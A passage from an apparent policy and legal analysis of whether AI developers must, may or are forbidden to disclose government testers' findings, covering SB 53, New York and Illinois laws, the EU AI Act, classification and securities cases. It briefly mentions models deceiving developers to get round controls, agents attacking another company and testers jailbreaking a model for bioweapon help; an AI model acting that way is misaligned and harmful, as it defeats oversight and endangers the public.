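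That item can cover government testers' findings. If a developer's framework says that AISI's tests will help determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, those tests look like part of an assessment under the framework, so the developer has to summarize the results. If the framework describes government testing as an additional source of advice, the developer has a better argument for leaving the results out. SB 53 requires the framework to cover the use of third parties to assess risks, but the developer chooses how much weight to give them. A developer can therefore reduce what it has to publish later by writing its framework narrowly.

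SB 53 requires only a summary and sets no minimum level of detail. It doesn't specify whether a developer has to give the number of test runs, describe the safeguards or name the version tested, although readers need all of these to interpret a result. Developers must publish the report conspicuously on their websites, but the law doesn't control where in a system card a result appears. OpenAI, for instance, put AISI's finding of out-of-bounds attacks in the body of its card for GPT-6 Astra but not in the overview.

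SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, but it doesn't require the developer to revise that report when a tester later finds something new. AISI published its comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol 25 days after the release. If OpenAI learned of the comparison only then, the transparency report requirement didn't cover it.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

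SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they are implementing and following their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to transparency reports, so both can apply to a blog post, an interview or a presentation to investors.

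The bans don't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose AISI tells a developer that its model failed every attempt at a biological task, the developer publishes this, and AISI later finds a mistake in its scoring. The exception should protect the developer's statement. It shouldn't protect a developer that has a written warning from AISI but writes that outside testers raised no concerns. The case is harder if the developer mentions the test but leaves out the warning, because the answer depends on when a partial account becomes misleading. A later section discusses that question.

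Developers may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But these rules apply only to information that would otherwise be in the document, so if a developer decides that AISI's findings don't belong in the report, readers get no notice that they were left out.

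SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. If a testing agreement with CAISI is such a contract and forbids the developer from publishing a result, SB 53 would not require the developer to publish it. An agreement with AISI would not have the same effect, because AISI is part of the British government.

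Only the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The penalty applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company barely above the revenue threshold. A smaller frontier developer that makes a misleading statement breaks the law but faces no penalty under this provision.

Enforcement also depends on the attorney general finding out about violations. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, warned that without strong outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That concern applies to government feedback, since a misleading summary of a private letter is hard to detect without the letter. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee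 on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law does not require them.

### What California receives in private

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company, normally every three months. Such use may begin long before a model's release. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

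Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or theft of a model that results in death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

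The July 2026 incident at AISI probably did not qualify as one that developers must report to California. AISI found no evidence of real harm, and the deception it described was not aimed at OpenAI or Anthropic. A government tester can therefore find alarming behaviour that developers don't have to report to the state as an incident. California will publish only anonymized, combined information about incidents, in yearly reports starting in 2027.

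Employees are another possible source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the transparency rules. Developers can't use contracts to prevent such reports. The attorney general could learn of a tester's private warning this way, but these reports are also exempt from public records requests.

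### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions as SB 53 and requires the same four summaries. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does the same. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

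Both laws also copy California's ban on misleading statements, its good-faith exception and its grounds for redaction. Neither defines "third-party evaluator", so the uncertainty about government testers is the same in all three states. The main differences are in timing, enforcement and checking.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
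| Who receives private reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the attorney general also receiving incident reports |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty for publication failures and misleading statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
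| Express exception for conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | No |

The last row could matter to a company that has signed a secrecy agreement with CAISI. In New York and Illinois, the company may redact information to protect national security or comply with a law, but the listed grounds don't include a contract alone. Federal law might override the state rule for other reasons.

New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement" before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and people to contact, but does not cover tests. More importantly, the law allows the state's new office to consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require more detail about government testing without a new law. A separate New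 York State Senate bill would have the office regulate third-party verifiers.

In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) distinguish the documents that companies publish from those they send only to regulators. They also describe a third kind of record, required in Connecticut, where large frontier developers must give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk. These summaries don't inform the public directly, but they can later be used to show what a company knew when it made a public statement.

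Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the California and New York laws rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves, while Illinois adds independent verification. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also identifies this audit as the significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

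An auditor, unlike an ordinary reader, could compare a system card with AISI's original feedback. But the audit assesses the developer's compliance, so the auditor would have no deviation to report if the law allowed the developer to leave out a finding and the card was not misleading without it.

### California's two laws on private assessors

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern private assessors of AI. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists 9 September as the approval date for SB 813, and CIO Dive reports that he signed both bills the same day.

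California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up independent verification organizations, private bodies that will assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the organizations' expertise, methods and independence. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

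These laws may make private assessments more credible, but they don't make CAISI or AISI verification organizations. The laws, as summarized, also don't require anyone to publish government feedback. AB 1405 might even keep some information private. The March 2026 version, as summarized in AGORA's *California AB 1405*, prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorization, though lawmakers could have changed this before passing the bill.

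### The EU's private model reports

The EU AI Act applies to providers that place models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

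Most of the resulting documentation goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with SB 53, under which the report is public. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but that has little to do with safety testing.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, explains how a provider can meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report, which covers the model's risks, the tests and the reasons for releasing it. The report must include available reports from independent external evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and explain whether outside input informed the decision to release. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the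 report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

The AI Office may therefore learn much more about a government test than the public does. It is also backed by stronger penalties. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

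### Voluntary promises and the missing federal law

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 mentioned governments more directly than the later state laws do. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI promised to explain how, if at all, outside actors such as governments were involved in assessing their models' risks. They also promised to be open with the public about their safety work, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They did not specifically promise to publish a government's findings. British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the commitments carried no legal penalty.

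The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Hiring the auditor would not by itself make CAISI's feedback public.

Congress does not appear to have passed a law requiring developers to publish the kind of information the three states require, and Executive Order 14409 creates only a voluntary testing framework. A future federal law could replace the state rules. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weaker national standard could leave the public with less information than California now requires.

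### When a tester objects and the developer releases the model anyway

Suppose AISI tests a large developer's model and gets past its safeguards in two hours. The model then gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. AISI advises the developer in writing not to release the model until someone outside the company has tested a better filter. The developer adds a filter, tests it internally and releases the model on schedule. Its framework provides for outside testing but leaves the release decision to the company's safety committee.

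Neither the state laws nor the EU rules explicitly require a developer to publish a tester's objection. In California, the developer should report that AISI was involved. It probably also has to summarize AISI's findings, because its framework makes outside testing part of the assessment. The developer could argue that the two-hour result no longer applies because of its new filter. That argument is weaker for AISI's other finding, because a filter does not remove the model's knowledge of biology.

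AISI's advice to wait is harder to fit into the required summaries, and much could depend on its wording. A developer might have to summarize "the risk exceeds the threshold in your framework," because it is the result of an assessment, but not "do not release the model," because it is a recommendation. Most readers would still guess one from the other.

The answer changes if the framework gives objections a formal role, for example by promising that the developer will resolve them with the tester before any release. The developer would then have to summarize the steps it took to keep that promise, and releasing the model with objections unresolved would break SB 53's requirement to follow the framework. This gives cautious developers a reason to leave such promises out of the framework.

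The developer also can't make materially false statements about the objection, such as writing that AISI supported the release. Even if it wrote only that "AISI tested the model before release", the ban on misleading statements might require it to disclose the objection, depending on what readers would reasonably take the sentence to mean. This could apply even though no item in the transparency report covers the objection.

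California might never see AISI's letter, because developers' private summaries to the state concern internal use and an objection to a public release is not a critical safety incident. If CAISI had written the letter, a conflicting federal contract or a national-security redaction could also keep the findings out of the public report.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require much the same report as California, but without the exception for federal contracts. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could ask for AISI's letter when checking whether the system card was misleading. If the auditor found a material breach, the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report. That could make the objection public, but probably months after customers had begun using the model.

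In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code would have to tell the AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable and whether outside input had informed its decision. If AISI counts as an independent external evaluator, the developer should also give the AI Office AISI's report, if available, subject to confidentiality. A public summary could describe the risks and the new filter without mentioning that AISI had advised against release. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should explain AISI's role in the assessment, but it has not promised to publish AISI's advice.

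## What developers are forbidden to disclose

A developer can usually publish a tester's finding even when no law requires it to. Sometimes it can't, because the finding is a state secret or the developer has signed a contract to keep it private. Whether a developer must disclose findings, whether it may, and whether it may disclose only some of them are separate questions, and companies can easily blur them. For example, a company that says "We can't discuss the results" might mean that an official has classified them or that it prefers not to discuss them.

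Suppose government testers find, in a classified test, that a model can break into a common type of power station controller. The developer is not required to publish this finding, and is not allowed to. That still leaves open whether it may tell customers that the government's tests went well.

### Classification

Classification is the strongest restriction, because disclosing classified information can be a crime. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and forbids classifying it to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. So the results of a test that a developer runs on its own computers don't become classified just because the NSA got similar ones. The main exception is nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it. A developer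 that tests its model on nuclear bomb-making may therefore have to keep its own results private.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts one reason for classifying the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, which is that a public test would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. She also points out that a company will presumably learn its own model's score, but employees without security clearance may not. If the people who write the system card are among them, they might unknowingly describe the model as safer than the government found it.

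Officials may be able to safely release some results of a classified test. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares AI testing with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government has published the technical thresholds at which those controls apply while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the level of cyber ability that triggers a review without releasing the test tasks. For now, Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers to expect to have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

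### Testing agreements

A developer may also have promised a tester to keep results private, and most of these promises aren't public. NIST has announced CAISI's agreements with the five major American developers, but its announcements don't give the confidentiality terms. The British government published its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are general, non-binding statements about cooperation and don't set detailed rules for publishing test results.

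OpenAI put AISI's findings in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, so its arrangement with AISI must allow some publication. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also described weaknesses that CAISI had found, but they later renegotiated their American agreements, and the new terms could be stricter.

Whether a developer can waive a confidentiality clause depends on whom the clause protects. A developer can normally waive a clause that stops CAISI's staff from revealing the developer's trade secrets, but only the government can waive one that protects CAISI's test methods. A company that cites "confidentiality" without explaining whose may be using a clause it could waive as an excuse not to disclose.

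Executive Order 14409 has the same ambiguity. The text in the Federal Register lets developers give the government access to a model subject to "nondisclosure requirements", which it lists with protections against insider threats and theft of intellectual property. In that context, the phrase most naturally refers to a limit on what officials can do with the developer's model, and it doesn't clearly prevent the developer from discussing the test results. The unpublished detailed terms could add such a restriction.

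### Export controls and unfixed weaknesses

Export controls restrict who can have a model, which is different from restricting what its developer can say about it. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable on 12 June 2026, and the resulting shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company was evidently still able to discuss the request, since it said publicly why it had limited the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

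The main US export regulations also generally don't cover unclassified technology that a company makes public without restriction. A developer is very unlikely to break them by reporting how often its model completed a simulated attack.

Secrecy is better justified when a weakness hasn't been fixed. If AISI finds a phrase that switches off a model's refusals, publishing the phrase would help attackers until the developer blocks it. Security researchers report ordinary software flaws privately to the maker, then publish them after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. The same applies when a model finds a flaw in another company's software, except that the AI developer has to wait for that company to fix it.

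This justifies keeping the method secret, usually for a limited time, but not hiding that the weakness exists, how serious it is or how long the testers took to find it. It is harder to set a time limit for AI models, because a developer may never completely fix a general jailbreak, and a rule of "no details until it's fixed" could keep the details secret forever.

### The unpublished framework for American tests

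The administration finished the framework for testing under Executive Order 14409 around the start of August 2026. On 4 August it showed the framework to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the reason for the secrecy was unclear and quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling".

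Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on meetings at the White House. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. The terms for the government's 30-day review include limits on employees' access to models, storage in high-security environments and detailed logs. None of the reported terms concerns what a developer may publish afterwards.

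Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework, the list of participants, the terms and the legal authority under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It argued in the complaint that the records would be valuable only for weeks because new models were already going through the secret review.

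The government first released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October, responding to a narrower version of the request, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. One was a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

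The government cited three FOIA exemptions for that document. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within and between agencies. Citing Exemption 1 means the government considers at least part of the framework classified. The Exemption 5 claim looks weaker if officials showed companies the same document, because in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to apply that exemption to communications between an agency and outside groups pursuing their own interests. But the companies may have seen a different version.

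In August a group of senators also asked for answers, warning that foreign customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" American process could suddenly cut off access, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Treasury on 28 September asking it to explain the secret testing arrangement. They also asked why the government had announced no federal investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. A second letter went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials a week later. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that this letter concerned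 the industry's influence on the framework.

*共和党斥AI危险论*, by 李 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the second letter. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that a May draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users, and let the government block a model with unacceptable risks. Officials made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The senators asked for the drafts, records of meetings with companies, and a 31-question survey the government had reportedly sent to the industry. They also asked which abilities the tests measure and what the government does when a model fails.

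The senators set a deadline of 19 October. Eleven days later, the government's list of records withheld in the FOIA case included a draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May, the kind of document they had requested.

The answer to the senators' last question would matter to investors. If failing a test can delay a launch, a developer's private result could affect its revenue. And if the framework restricts what developers can say, investors can't currently tell whether a developer's silence is required or voluntary.

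### How securities law treats state secrets

Two SEC rules forbid companies with classified information, such as makers of military aircraft, to include it in securities documents. Rule 0-6 covers reports and other documents filed under the Securities Exchange Act. Securities Act Rule 171 covers registration statements, including the S-1, and other documents that a company uses to sell securities. Both rules apply to information that a US agency has classified, under an executive order, to protect national defence or foreign policy.

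Before a company leaves information out of a filing on secrecy grounds, it must take the material to the appropriate agency and get a written statement that the information is classified or that the agency is still deciding whether it is. The company files this statement in place of the information and may rely on it. If an AI developer left a classified test result out of its S-1 this way, the SEC would know that something was missing.

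Neither rule covers a result that is confidential only under a contract, or a British secret that no US agency has classified. If AISI gave a developer such a result in confidence, the developer could not rely on either rule when dealing with its duties to investors.

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents is narrower still. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The US attorney general can delay the report by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary cases another 60, for a total of 120 days. Any further delay needs an order from the SEC.

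This exception could cover hackers stealing a model from a listed developer, but not a government test that found the model could hack others, because the rule concerns incidents on the company's own information systems.

### Reassuring statements that a secret contradicts

Rule 171 forbids including classified information, so in the power station example the developer would have to leave the finding out of its prospectus. The rule would not allow the developer to include a false statement instead, such as "government testing found no serious cyber risk".

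A developer can obey both the secrecy rules and the fraud rules by not mentioning government testing at all or, if the tester agrees, by writing that it took part in classified tests whose results it can't discuss. Congress has given companies only narrow protection from liability in this area. A company that follows an agency head's written national security directive is not liable under the Exchange Act's accounting-records provisions, but it can still be liable for misleading investors.

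The best argument for letting developers say that government testers found no serious risk is that leaving the statement out can reveal a secret result. If a developer includes it in five system cards and drops it from the sixth, readers will guess why. But the developer created this problem by advertising its good results. It could instead use the same neutral sentence about classified tests in every card, just as intelligence agencies refuse to confirm or deny certain things whether or not they are true.

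The sentence "The government tested our model before release" is harder to judge, because it is accurate but might still be misleading under the half-truth rule, which the next section covers. Even if it is misleading, an investor's fraud lawsuit could fail because the investor may not be able to use a classified report needed as evidence. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court left both sides where they were before the lawsuit because state secrets prevented a court from hearing the company's defence.

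### Should AI findings be as secret as bank examiners' findings?

Banks are already subject to the kind of secrecy that some AI developers might want. Federal examiners inspect a bank, rate it from 1 (strongest) to 5 and list problems it must fix. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, these ratings and findings are confidential supervisory information and belong to the Fed, even when they are in the bank's own files. The bank can share them with its directors and, under certain conditions, with its lawyers and auditors, but can't publish them without permission.

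One reason for this is that managers might tell examiners less, and examiners might write less bluntly, if they expected investors to read everything. In a 1992 case about a subpoena to the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal appeals court described bank supervision as a continuous, informal exchange that depends on both sides communicating freely. The other reason is that a published warning about a bank could start a run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can fail if enough customers demand their money at once, even if its loans are sound.

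The argument from candour partly applies to AI. CAISI and AISI depend on developers' consent, so a developer that feared publication could stop cooperating, whereas a bank can't refuse an examination. But AI testers learn much of what they know by running the model, and publishing the results doesn't make those tests less informative.

The argument that secrecy prevents bank runs hardly applies to AI developers, because customers who leave a developer after a bad test don't make its model more dangerous. Publishing an unfixed weakness can cause harm directly, but that is a reason to delay publication until the weakness is fixed, not to keep it secret permanently.

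Bank customers also get protections in return for the secrecy. Regulators can order a bank to fix a problem or shut the bank down, and the government insures most deposits up to $250,000. Even then, secrecy can hide a regulator's slowness. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the public learned this only afterwards. CAISI cannot order a fix, and users of the models it tests have no comparable insurance, so copying only the secrecy would leave the public without these protections.

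Two features of the banking rules would be worth copying for AI. The ban on disclosure covers good ratings as well as bad ones, so a bank can't advertise good ratings and hide bad ones. A similar ban would stop AI developers from quoting only the testers' praise, though it would also have kept AISI's findings out of OpenAI's system card. The banking rules also generally exclude documents that a bank prepares for its own business, so a bank can't make its records of a bad loan secret by showing them to an examiner. A similar exclusion would leave an AI developer responsible for what its own tests had found.

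### Confidentiality agreements can't block reports to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids hindering anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with a limited exception for lawyers' work for their clients. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

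In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, that OpenAI's agreements with its staff violated the same rule. They alleged that OpenAI had banned employees from disparaging it, with no exception for disclosures to the SEC, required its consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

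If a developer assures investors that testers raised no concerns, a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop an employee who has read AISI's written warning from telling the SEC. This protection doesn't cover sending the warning to a newspaper, and it doesn't declassify anything. An employee with a classified report can't submit it through the SEC's ordinary tip form and would need advice on how to report it securely.

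## When a partial summary is misleading

A developer can break the law by publishing part of what a government tester found, even when no law required it to publish anything. US securities law is the best guide to when this happens, because courts have often ruled on companies' partial accounts of private talks with a regulator, usually the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Courts may also draw on these cases when interpreting the state AI laws' bans on misleading statements.

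### Silence and half-truths

Rule 10b-5(b) bars a company from making "any untrue statement of a material fact" (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). It also bars the company from omitting a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading, "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made".

The second part clearly covers half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether it also covers pure omissions. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because of the decline in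 that fuel, and its stock fell 41%.

Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie's silence was misleading because an SEC regulation required it to report known trends likely to affect its revenue. The justices unanimously disagreed. Even if a company breaks a duty to disclose something, an investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) has to point to a statement that the omission made misleading. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

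A developer that publishes nothing about government testing makes a pure omission, but only in "circumstances that do not give any special significance to that silence". If a developer lists "all external tests of this model" and leaves out AISI's, the list is a half-truth. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules after the ruling, and registration statements such as the S-1 are subject to stricter law, which the next section covers.

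Langevoort (2025) criticizes how the Supreme Court came to protect corporate silence. The Court first held that silence is fraud only if there was a prior duty to disclose in *Chiarella v. United States*, an insider-trading case, which involved anonymous trading by people who say nothing to each other. It later extended this requirement to companies in a footnote that the decision did not depend on. Langevoort thinks the Court could have treated corporate disclosure as a separate question.

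Under the half-truth rule, a developer that publishes an honest but incomplete summary of AISI's findings risks a lawsuit that a silent competitor avoids. SB 53 partly removes this advantage of silence if its "third-party evaluators" include government testers. A large developer would then have to write at least one sentence about them, and the rule can apply to that sentence.

### When an opinion misleads

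Developers often express safety claims as beliefs, such as "we believe the model is safe to release". The leading case on such statements is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's stock then also sued, noting that one of the company's lawyers had warned of a "heightened risk" of liability over one contract.

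The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But it rejected Omnicare's argument that a sincere opinion can never mislead by omission. Under that rule, a company could escape liability for half-truths by putting "we believe" in front of nearly any claim.

An opinion can mislead because investors reasonably assume that the speaker has some basis for it. The Court's example was "We believe our conduct is lawful." The company might honestly believe this, but an investor would still have cause to complain if the company hadn't consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that "the Federal Government was taking the opposite view".

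The Court also gave an example of an omission that does not mislead. Suppose six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts that it is legal. The company can say it believes the practice is legal without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if he turns out to be right, because investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion.

For cases between these examples, the answer depends on context. Investors read an opinion together with the warnings around it and the customs of the industry. They also expect a more specific opinion to rest on more careful work. For instance, they are more likely to assume that a company measured its filter's performance if it says "we believe our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons" than if it says "we believe our filter works well."

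CAISI is part of the federal government, so the Court's example fits it almost literally. AISI isn't, but the reasoning should extend to it, because investors care that an informed public body disagrees with the company, whichever country that body belongs to. The Court also noted that relying on regulators' advice may sometimes be enough to meet investors' expectations, so a developer whose tester had checked and approved a fix would have a good basis for saying that it believed the fix worked.

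Under *Omnicare*, investors have to identify particular facts about the company's knowledge or inquiries that make the opinion misleading, which the Court called "no small task". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare itself was liable.

### Sanofi's silence about the FDA's doubts

A year later, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Omnicare* to private feedback from a regulator in *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig.* (2016), also known as *Tongue v. Sanofi*. The case concerned Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug. Patients needed only two annual courses of it, while the usual drugs required daily or weekly doses, so patients in a trial would know which treatment they were getting. The drug's developers therefore used single-blind studies, in which either the patient or the researcher knows which treatment the patient is getting. In a double-blind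 study neither knows, so their expectations are less likely to bias the results.

The FDA had been raising this problem since at least 2002, when it told an earlier owner of the drug that the early trials would not substantially support an application. In 2006 it was more encouraging, saying that a study in which patients knew which treatment they were getting might be adequate if the drug's effect was large. In 2007 it "strongly recommend[ed]" a better-blinded design to the next owner, Genzyme, but added that it might accept the existing one if the results showed an "extremely large effect". It let Genzyme enrol patients in the final trials anyway. In March 2010 it warned that the lack of blinding would cause "serious difficulties in interpreting the results", and in 2011 it called the problem "a major concern".

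Sanofi bought Genzyme in 2011. For each share, it paid $74 and a contingent value right, a tradable security that would pay $1 if the FDA approved the drug Lemtrada by 31 March 2014 and more if it sold well. The deal documents put the chance of approval by the deadline at 90% and forecast approval in late 2012, but didn't mention the FDA's doubts. Sanofi's chief executive later called the trial data "nothing short of stunning", and in October 2013 said he felt "pretty, pretty relaxed" about the company's late-stage drugs.

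On 8 November 2013 the FDA published its past warnings, along with new criticism from two of its reviewers. The rights fell from $2.00 to $0.77, and then to $0.32 after Sanofi announced in December that the FDA had rejected the drug. The FDA approved Lemtrada in November 2014 without new final-stage trials, too late for the $1 payment.

Investors sued and lost in both courts. The Second Circuit found no serious conflict between the FDA's feedback and the company's optimism, because the FDA had said a large effect could make up for the weak design, and the effect was large. The judges also thought these investors should have known what to expect. They had bought a complex security tied to FDA approval, the FDA had publicly recommended double-blind trials since 1998, and the company had disclosed that its trials were single-blind.

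The praise for the trial data had even less to do with the FDA's doubts. Sanofi was preparing to sell Lemtrada around the world, and at least 30 countries had approved it by early 2014, so saying the drug worked well did not imply that American regulators agreed.

The judges accepted that the investors would have wanted to know about the feedback and might have acted on it, and that a layperson might have taken the company's statements as a promise of success. They didn't think this was enough. They declined to decide whether companies are generally free to withhold a regulator's interim feedback.

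The decision is weakest on the 90% estimate. Genzyme published the estimate in March 2011, before it had results from the final trials and a year after the FDA had warned about interpreting them. Its earlier data were promising, but it couldn't yet know whether the effect would be large enough. The judges relied partly on how the trials turned out, though it would have been fairer to ask what supported the estimate at the time.

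### Arena and the rat study

In May 2007 Arena Pharmaceuticals told the FDA that its weight-loss drug, lorcaserin, had caused cancer in rats, according to Courthouse News. The company suspected that prolactin, a hormone linked to cancer in rats, was the cause and that people didn't face the same risk. The FDA asked for follow-up studies to test this theory. It also asked for reports every two months, which investors later described as highly unusual. In February 2009 Arena reported that the follow-up studies had confirmed the connection with prolactin.

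Arena's chief executive, Jack Lief, then told investors he was confident the FDA would approve the drug. The company cited animal studies as evidence that the drug was safe, and A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Shareholder Action* (2016) highlights the company's reference to "all the animal studies". Arena did not mention the cancers in rats or the FDA's requests.

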